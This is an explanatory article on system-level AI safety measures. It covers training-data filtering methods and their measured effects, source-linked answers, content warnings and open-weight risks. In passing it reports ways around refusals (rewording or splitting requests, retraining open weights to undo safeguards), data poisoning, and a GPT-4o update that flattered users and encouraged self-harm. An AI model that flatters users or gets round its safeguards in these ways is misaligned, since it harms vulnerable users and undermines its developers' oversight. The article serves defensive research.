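# System-level design as a safety mechanism: training-data filtering, source-linked answers and content warnings

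## What does it mean to build safety into a system rather than into each answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, and some answers can do harm. An answer may help someone build a weapon, mislead a patient about a medicine, or expose a vulnerable reader to unexpected material. Developers guard against much of this by training the underlying model to refuse certain requests. They also build safeguards into the whole system that apply whatever the user asks. Three of these are filtering the model's training data, linking factual claims in answers to their sources, and warning users about content before they read it.

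A system-level safety measure is one that designers set for the whole system, so that it applies to every interaction without a new decision about each answer. Refusal requires such a decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, surveys the usual ways of teaching refusal in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Developers train the model to imitate examples in which an assistant declines a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions. They also have people, or another AI system given written principles, compare answers, and they reward the model for the kind of answer preferred. With each new request, it is uncertain whether this training will carry over. The Forum notes that a user may get an answer by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, while a model trained too hard against such tricks may refuse ordinary medical questions.

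The boundary between the two approaches is not always clear. A warning about distressing material appears on only some answers, so part of the system has to detect the subject. The warning is still a system-level measure, because the designers set the rule in advance and the system applies it to every answer. Some developers use the word "system" more narrowly, to mean the safeguards around a model, which excludes the filtering of training data.

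### From training data to the reader

Developers build an assistant in stages, and each safety measure belongs to a particular stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes data collection as the first stage. Developers gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean it, delete duplicates and remove some of what they do not want the model to learn.

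Pretraining comes next and is the longest stage of training. The model learns to predict very large amounts of text or images, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet learned to behave like an assistant.

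Many developers then add a shorter stage called midtraining, or annealing. The term has no standard definition, and Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. The data at this stage are more specialised, often code, mathematics or worked instructions, though developers keep mixing in general text. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from quantity of data to quality, along with a rapid fall in the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their experimental models on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and annealed them on another 50 billion. A developer who wants to keep a scientific subject out of a model has to filter the data for both stages, because midtraining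 tends to add scientific text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses some requests. It uses far less data than pretraining but far more human labour.

A finished model is only part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access, content processing and connections to other software. The added parts that matter most for source links and warnings are retrieval and the interface. In retrieval, the system fetches documents, for example by web search, and gives them to the model as it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models that anyone can download, describes a browsing tool that lets a model search the web and open pages, partly to improve accuracy and partly to reach information newer than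 its training data. The interface is everything the reader sees, including links and notices.

### One assistant, three requests

Suppose a health charity runs a public assistant for questions about health and biology. Students, patients and worried relatives use it, and it cannot distinguish between them. It receives three requests.

Data filtering is meant to prevent a model from having a dangerous ability at all, such as knowing how to alter a dangerous virus so that it spreads more easily. If the developers removed the relevant material before training, the model should be unable to give useful help to a user who asks how to do this, even one who has found a way around its refusals. The drawback is that much of the same material has good uses. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which enables a model to assist with vaccine development but could also help someone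 modify a pathogen. Filtering also affects only what the model learned in training. If the assistant can search the web, a retrieved document may supply what the training data lacked.

Another user asks whether a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, is right for an elderly mother with kidney disease. A health assistant should know about warfarin, but its answer could be wrong, or right for some other patient, and the user could believe it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar case, a 75-year-old woman whose irregular heartbeat raises her risk of stroke, but whose kidney disease and history of falls raise her risk of internal bleeding if she takes the drug. Even an experienced doctor needs time to judge an answer about her. In a source-linked answer, each factual claim has a link to the document that is supposed to support it, such as a prescribing guideline. This is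 meant to keep unsupported claims from misleading the reader. The link does not make the claim true, and it helps directly only if the reader opens it and can understand the document. The charity might add an accuracy disclaimer, a notice that the answer may be wrong and is not professional advice.

The third request is for an explanation of why some teenagers harm themselves. Even a correct, well-sourced answer can upset the reader. The interface can show a content warning before or with the material so that readers can prepare themselves or stop. The warning does not change the model or the text of the answer. If the person asking is in danger, a warning is not enough, and the assistant needs other provisions, such as a route to a crisis line.

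The three measures also require different evidence. Researchers judge a training-data filter by testing what the model can do, including after someone has tried to restore the ability the filter was meant to remove. To evaluate source links, they need to compare each claim with its document and then study how readers use the links. Evidence about warnings has to come from readers alone.

### Knowledge and propensity

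In discussions of filtering, a model's knowledge is the information and capabilities it has, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model may have detailed knowledge of how a virus passes between mammals and still have a strong tendency to decline questions about it.

O'Brien and colleagues use the distinction to hypothesize where filtering should work, in an attempt to reconcile conflicting experiments. They argue that scientific and engineering facts are precise and that a model learns them from a small subset of its training documents, so a developer who finds and removes those documents can hope to remove the knowledge. Toxic language and a readiness to comply with harmful requests do not require precise knowledge, so on this view a developer cannot expect to remove them by deleting documents on a subject. They suggest that some exposure to bad behaviour may even help a model resist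 it.

The charity's assistant shows why the difference matters. Helping someone alter a virus depends on knowledge that few people have. A reply that encouraged self-harm would require no special knowledge, only a bad tendency in the model. To answer the warfarin question well, the model or the retrieved guideline must supply the right facts, and the model must tend not to assert more than those facts support.

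Refusal training makes a model less likely to answer harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Anyone who undoes the refusals can therefore still get the knowledge, which is the main argument for trying to keep it out of the model.

### Two published ways of dividing the layers

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Several organisations have published schemes for sorting safeguards into layers, on the principle that one layer may catch what another misses. The sorting depends heavily on who does it, as two of these schemes show.

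Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, part of its training material for people who build generative AI applications, groups safeguards into four layers. At the model layer, builders choose a model that suits the task and may fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. The safety system layer holds the controls the hosting platform provides, such as filters that sort content into four severity levels in each of five categories, including self-harm. The "system message and grounding" layer covers the standing instructions builders give the model and the trusted documents they retrieve for it. The user experience layer covers the application itself and its documentation, where Microsoft asks builders to be open about what the system can and cannot do.

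The Frontier Model Forum groups mitigations by method into five kinds. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, and behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse and to act as intended. Detection and intervention means monitoring inputs and outputs and stepping in when something looks wrong. Access control determines who may use the model and what the model itself may access. The "supporting ecosystem" consists of the information and tools that developers give to governments and others for their own defence.

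| Measure | Nearest layer in Microsoft's scheme | Nearest kind in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Model, but only through the choice of a model | Capability limitation |
| Refusal training | Model | Behavioural alignment |
| Source-linked answers | System message and grounding; user experience | None |
| Content warnings | User experience | None |

The gaps in the table follow from the purposes of the two schemes. Microsoft addresses builders who start from a model that someone else has trained, so the pretraining data are already fixed. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on severe dangers to public safety, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, which excludes harms such as a misled patient or a distressed reader. Neither scheme naturally covers all three measures, so a charity that followed only one could easily overlook a request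 its users are bound to make.

### Open and closed weights

The number of these layers a developer controls depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. With closed weights, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet. With open weights, anyone can download, run and change the model. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers release neither the training data nor the training code.

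The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. Even at one intermediate level, where the developer sells access through an API, it has less control over source links and warnings. An API is a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can still monitor and block the traffic, but those companies build the interface and decide whether their customers see a source or a warning.

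*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that while a model's weights stay closed, its developer can update safety filters, withdraw access, monitor use or shut the system down. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o. After OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two downloadable models, because copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers keep working even if a hosting site deletes its own.

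Retrieval, links and warnings are especially easy to lose because they are part of the software around the model, which whoever downloads the model can supply or leave out. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to run with or without the browsing tool, so the person who sets up the system chooses whether to include it. OpenAI says some developers will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections in its own products. It called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may link every claim to its own guidelines, and do it better than the original developer would have, but the developer can no longer ensure that anyone does this.

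*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, shifts much of the burden of safety to the period before release. It observes that user identity checks, input and output restrictions, and deployment oversight all require control of the interface between user and model. Data filtering does not, because its effects are in the weights and remain in every copy. The question is somewhat urgent because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months.

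The effects of filtering are not permanent either, because someone who has the weights can train the model on the material that the developer left out. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They think the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining so laborious that few people will manage it.

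## How is unwanted material found and removed from training data?

A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model has to find the documents that cover it, usually among hundreds of millions that do not. That is too much text for people to read, so software has to sort it. Most language-model pretraining still relies on simple rules that drop pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). These rules are of little use for filtering out a scientific subject, because harmful and harmless texts share much of their vocabulary.

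### A filter step by step

O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a good example because they describe it in unusual detail. They first defined its target as harmless knowledge close to what the maker of a biological weapon would need. They took the target's boundaries from WMDP, a public set of expert-written test questions with an accompanying collection of scientific papers, so they did not have to decide for themselves where dangerous biology begins. They acknowledge that a developer releasing a real product would have to make that decision, and that it usually leaves grey areas.

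The team then needed labelled examples. The WMDP collection includes 24,453 papers that contain the target knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. A filter trained only on these would learn to recognise papers, but the same knowledge may appear on the web as a lecture, a news article or an exam. The team therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms. It also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages. The final training set held 198,184 documents, about a third of them on the target subject.

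The first of two scoring stages uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. Llama extracted candidate terms from the target papers and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The team kept only terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in those papers. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Documents with fewer than two listed terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stay in the training data without further review.

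The rest go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained further on the labelled examples. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1. Many documents are too long to process at once, so the classifier scores them in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a set threshold. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the two stages with three snippets. A text on the steps for creating a pathogen triggers the blocklist and scores above the threshold, so the filter removes it. Advice to cover one's cough also mentions pathogens, but it scores low and the filter keeps it. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus does not reach the classifier because it contains no listed term.

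For every million documents in the midtraining data, the blocklist flagged 93,600. The classifier confirmed 49,600 of these for removal and returned the other 44,000.

To make a fair comparison, the team had to make up for the removed text. Otherwise the filtered models would have trained on less text, and on less science in particular, and either could explain a poor result in biology. They replaced the removed midtraining documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. They also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

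With both stages applied to all the data, the filter used 0.83% as much computation as the training itself, or 0.61% when the classifier reviewed only the midtraining data. About half of the 0.83% went to generating the rewritten examples, and less than a third to scanning the documents. The total is low because the blocklist takes almost no computation to run and leaves the classifier with less than a tenth of the documents.

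### Precision, recall and the threshold

A filter's precision is the share of the documents it removes that are unwanted. Its recall is the share of all unwanted documents that it removes. If a dataset holds 45 unwanted documents and a filter removes 100 documents, 44 of them unwanted, its precision is 44% and its recall is 44/45, or about 98%. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had almost exactly this precision and recall on a test set of papers and web pages.

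Researchers often combine the two in a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The blocklist's F1 score is 0.61. A filter needs both high precision and high recall to score well. One that removed everything would have perfect recall, but its F1 would be close to zero if unwanted documents were rare. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which a developer may not want, because missing one paper on making a virus more contagious could matter more than wrongly removing a thousand pages about sport.

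Precision also depends on how common the unwanted material is. A filter that catches 98% of unwanted documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others would have a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half unwanted. In a million web pages of which 1,000 are unwanted, the same filter would remove 980 unwanted pages and 49,950 harmless ones, and its precision would fall below 2%. A good result on a balanced test set may therefore be a poor guide to how precise the filter will be on the web.

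The blocklist probably did worse than 44% on ordinary web pages for this reason. It had flagged all 75,000 pages that Llama labelled, but Llama marked only about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as on the target subject. The classifier is meant to keep the rest in the training data.

How many documents it saves from removal depends on the threshold. The team trained models at two thresholds, and the table shows how each affects a million midtraining documents.

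| Filter | Flagged by the blocklist | Removed | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 93,600 | 93,600 | 0 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 93,600 | 49,600 | 44,000 |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 93,600 | 20,200 | 73,400 |

Lowering the threshold can only add to the documents removed, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. At a threshold of 0.0105, the filter removes a document even when its score is very low. The team chose this threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to letting target text through. Thresholds do not carry over from one classifier to another, because each spreads its scores differently. Researchers at Anthropic chose 0.939 for theirs.

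### Why the best test score did not make the best filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in order to remove it from training data.

| Method | How it judges a document | Cost | F1 on synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written set of rules | High | 0.96 |
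| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained further on labelled examples, gives a score | Moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of them trained further on harmful documents | High | Lower |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but with harmful documents placed in one model's prompt | High | Lower |
| FastText | Weighs the words and word pairs in the text | Very low | Lower |
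| Named-entity match | Measures how densely names from a list of sensitive items occur | Lowest | Not scored |

The two holdout-loss methods use a model trained heavily on weapons literature, which should predict other weapons literature unusually well. If it predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably weapons literature too.

The prompted classifier had the best score, but running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The team therefore scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier and tried the prompted one only as a second step. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data. The two-step filter slightly raised the models' performance on questions about weapons, while the fine-tuned classifier alone reduced it. Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement either, so the team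 kept only the fine-tuned classifier.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that their test documents were synthetic, because they had no labelled real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version of it without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Web pages are much more varied than answers to exam questions, so skill at sorting such answers may not carry over to web pages. They also suspect that harm in this field is too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody has written down.

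The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier because the same model wrote the documents and judged them. The differences call for some caution too. A gap of 0.02 in F1 is small, and models trained without any filter answered only 33.7% of the weapons questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so there was little room for one filter to outperform another. Still, the experiment gives developers a good reason to choose a filter by training models on the data it keeps, even though this takes far more compute than calculating a test score.

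Checking a sample of real pages by hand or with a stronger model is a precaution that takes fewer resources, and it can reveal many errors. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports such an audit of a safety classifier that had scored a large web corpus. Of 975 documents the classifier had put in its most severe category, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and computer code. The errors did limited damage because the project used the scores only to select pages for annotation and kept the pages in its training data. Deleting everything in the category would have removed mostly harmless text.

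### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document to remove one unwanted paragraph wastes the rest, but keeping it is risky because models can learn from short passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from occasional bits of French in its English training pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention this case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where they argue that filters should work on individual tokens. They tested the idea by trying to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

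For each token that a model predicts in pretraining, the training algorithm measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of interfering with this process:

- **Masking the loss.** The algorithm ignores the error on medical tokens, so the model gets no practice in predicting them. The tokens stay in the text and still help the model predict what follows.
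- **Replacing the tokens.** The algorithm ignores the same errors, and a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token in the text.

If a biography contains a few lines about heart surgery, masking keeps the whole text available to the model as context, but the model may learn something about surgery from how those lines relate to later ones. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. In the experiments, replacement suppressed medical ability more strongly than masking did.

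Labelling the tokens is difficult because, although people can say whether a document is about medicine, nobody has marked up millions of individual words. Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One Claude model wrote a description of each feature, and another picked out the medical descriptions. Rathi and Radford then discarded the features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.

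A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, however weakly, and this step repeated until no more tokens were added. The second rule is meant to capture phrases such as "insert the catheter", where all three words belong to the medical instruction but only the last is a medical term.

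Running this procedure over a whole corpus would take far too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens and trained a much smaller classifier on that sample. The classifier pairs a model that reads from left to right with one that reads from right to left, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words on either side. A pair with 122 million parameters in total reached an F1 of 0.88 on web text, compared with 0.81 for the 395-million-parameter version of ModernBERT, and larger pairs reached 0.89.

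Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training a series of models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When the two methods made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less harm to their ability to predict biology text. The document classifier had the higher F1 score, at 0.94, but the two scores are not really comparable because one classifier sorts documents and the other sorts words. A mistake about a document affects every word in it.

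They also found that randomly flipping a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective, while further errors did progressively less damage. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate to some extent by lowering the threshold for removal. This removes a good deal of harmless text but a larger share of the unwanted text, and a sufficiently large model can relearn the harmless subjects from what is left. The resulting model is somewhat worse at everything. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents, rather than individual tokens, made only slightly worse filters.

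This method, like every classifier discussed so far, finds text about a subject, but the developer wants to find text that makes a model better at it. Some passages may contribute to an ability without mentioning the subject, and this type of filter will leave them in.

### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

When a filter misses unwanted material, the model learns from it as it does from any other training data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose addressing this with knowledge localisation, which lets the model train on unwanted material but steers what it learns into a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Their version is called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM).

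The developer first reserves a few components in every layer of the network. The training data fall into three groups, and the algorithm treats each differently:

| Label on the text | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | Only the reserved part of the model changes |
| Safe | The reserved part is switched off, so the rest learns to work without it |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Training proceeds as normal |

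When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates some labelling errors. Once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise in the unwanted subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part too, although nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each part of the network. Removing the reserved part therefore also removes much of what the network learned from text the classifier missed.

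The first test used simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and aimed to remove the Spanish. Leaving a chosen share of the Spanish unlabelled gave exact control over the error rate. With 20% of it unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the resulting model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked through, whereas ordinary filtering would have let all of it through. The leak stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

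A second test was closer to real conditions. The team trained a model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels. Articles labelled as medicine or chemistry may also contain plenty of biology, which a weak filter that removed only the biology articles missed. A strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science caught more of it, but the model learned less about those subjects. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Biology knowledge was about as hard to restore by further training after SGTM as after strict filtering.

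SGTM reduced the model's general performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. The method was tested only on small models, with at most 254 million parameters, and only by how well they predict text, which is an indirect measure of what they can do. Biology made up nearly 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably a much larger share than dangerous material makes up in real training data.

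It is unclear whether labelling errors will become more serious as models grow, and nobody has published a test at the scale where this would matter most. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which a roughly constant number of bad documents is enough to influence a model of any size. If the same holds for missed documents, filters will have to become more accurate as datasets grow. In Shilov and colleagues' own tests, however, leakage from SGTM shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found that ordinary filtering became more effective with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

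*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends localisation by putting different kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, one such model came close to matching several models that each had a different subject filtered out. Anthropic, which collaborated on the project, has not used the method in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either filtering or localisation to separate them cleanly.

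### What filters remove by mistake

A filter's errors are rarely random. O'Brien and colleagues checked samples of what their two-stage filter had removed and found an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a report on oil prices that discussed fears about a new coronavirus variant, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code. The references to the pandemic are the obvious explanation for the first two. The filter also removed translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had been trained only on English. Losing some basketball results hardly matters for a model meant to know less about viruses. The damage is greater when the errors fall mainly on one group of people, as two older cases show.

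C4 is a collection of web text from 2019 that Google used to train several early language models. Its makers deleted any page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the collection without this step to see what was missing. The filter had removed about 30 million pages, which made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were thus about three times as long as the ones that stayed, as expected, since a longer page is more likely to contain at least one listed word.

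Only 31% of the removed pages in a large sample were mainly sexual, while others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identities that the researchers checked, pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of these removed pages and found that 36% of those containing the word "gay" and 22% of those containing "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage.

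The list also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a program trained on tweets assigned each page to a dialect, but the gap is too wide for errors in that step to explain. Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists on web text at all. The later pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It looks for technical terms instead of common words, requires two of them, and in its two-stage form uses a classifier to make the final decision.

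OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how the company filtered sexual and violent pictures from the training data of its image generator. To check the filters, the company trained two versions of an earlier generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended, but it was also more biased towards some demographic groups.

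The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in DALL-E's training data, and "man" only 6% less. Sexual images on the web show women more often than men, so even a filter that made no mistakes would have removed more pictures of women. The classifiers may have widened the gap by wrongly flagging harmless pictures of women.

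OpenAI corrected this by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training. In the simplest case, if filtering leaves 860 of 1,000 pictures of women and 940 of 1,000 pictures of men, each remaining picture of a woman would count 1.16 times and each of a man 1.06 times, which restores the original balance. After the correction, the two words were within about 1% of their original frequency. Reweighting cannot restore the variety of the lost pictures, because it only gives more weight to those that remain. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI made the filters less selective for the next version of its generator, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

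## Does a model trained without dangerous knowledge stay without it?

A model may still be able to answer questions about a subject after a filter removes most of the documents on it, because it can learn from documents the filter missed or work out answers from related subjects. Researchers therefore test how much of the subject a filtered model has learned by the end of its training, and then how hard it is to add the rest through further training.

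Both tests need an unfiltered model for comparison, since a small model may do badly on questions about viruses even if nobody filtered its data. In the best experiments, researchers train several models from scratch in the same way and change only the filtering. This is expensive; O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000.

### A test that rewards guessing

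O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using unfiltered data for one and data that had passed through different versions of the filter for the others. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, the same biology questions they had used to define the filter's target. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is harmless material that stands in for dangerous knowledge. One question, for example, is which viral vectors (viruses that laboratories adapt to carry genes) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of 25%.

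The team distrusted this test because someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46% without knowing any biology. To check for such shortcuts, they gave three larger models only the four answer choices for each question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got 405 of the 1,273 questions right this way, so the team dropped those and kept the other 868.

The questions that the team kept probably still leave some room for guesswork. The published figures imply that the three models answered between 27% and 34% of them correctly without seeing the question text. The team therefore also used a cloze test, in which the model sees the question but not the alternatives. The researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and count the most probable as its choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because it leaves out those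 that make no sense without the full list, such as questions with "all of the above" among the answers.

| Filtering | Biology, shortcut questions removed | Biology, cloze test | MMLU (57 general subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
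| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They kept some of their advantage over chance on the multiple-choice questions, although part of it may be guesswork. Their general scores hardly changed. The averages rose slightly, but mostly because of one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, so they are not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

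Two of the filtered models would have scored 40% and 41% on the original test, but much of that came from the 405 questions with shortcuts, which they answered correctly about half the time. Someone who saw only the overall scores might have concluded that the filter had left a good deal of knowledge in place.

The models might also have scored low because the filter had removed exam questions along with the biology, leaving them less used to the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach the target subject. Both models improved by about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points.

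### How Anthropic arrived at a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, also trained pairs of models with and without filtering, and gave both models in each pair the same number of documents. They reported that filtering had reduced performance on questions about weapons by 33%. The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or by 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score that exceeds guessing:

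- Without filtering, the model's margin over guessing was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points.
- With filtering, the margin was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points.
- The model therefore lost 2.9 of 8.7 points, or 33%.

This is a reasonable way to measure the drop, because a model that knew nothing about weapons would still score about 25% by guessing. But when the margin above 25% is small, a slight change in accuracy is a large percentage of it. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for each accuracy. If the two errors are independent, the drop could easily be anywhere from 2.3 to 3.5 points, or 27% to 40% of the margin.

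The filter of O'Brien and colleagues looks stronger by the same calculation. The model in the third row of the table lost half its margin on the multiple-choice questions and 84% of it on the cloze test. But the two studies used different models, questions and filters. O'Brien and colleagues also included a lot of scientific text in midtraining so that their unfiltered model would do well in biology, which gave their filter more knowledge to remove.

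At the threshold Anthropic's team chose, filtering caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. The team left to future research the question of whether further training could restore what the filter had removed.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

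Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered medicine, and expressed the result as a compute slowdown. To calculate it, they measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict it equally well:

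slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token filtering that replaced medical tokens was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

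Rathi and Radford increased training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. By this rule, the token-filtered model matched an ordinary model of about 20 million parameters, and the document-filtered one matched an ordinary model of about 330 million. Twenty million parameters is smaller than any model in their series, so the slowdown figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models they measured. The slowdown also does not measure the work needed to teach the finished model medicine, which turns out to be far less.

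The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but caused no noticeable loss in other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One token-filtered model attributed botulism, a form of poisoning usually caught from food, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

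The effect also depends on filtering from the start. When Rathi and Radford let a model train on unfiltered text for the first 40% of pretraining, filtering became about ten times less effective.

The slowdown grew with model size, and Roland and colleagues later found the same trend in larger language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports it too in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. One test measured the correlation between each model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and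 by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

These figures show that filtering can become more effective as models get larger, even though the filtered models also learn more about the unwanted subject. They improve more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap between the two widens. For a developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone do harm, what the filtered model can do matters more than the size of the gap.

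### Learning to refuse questions about an unknown subject

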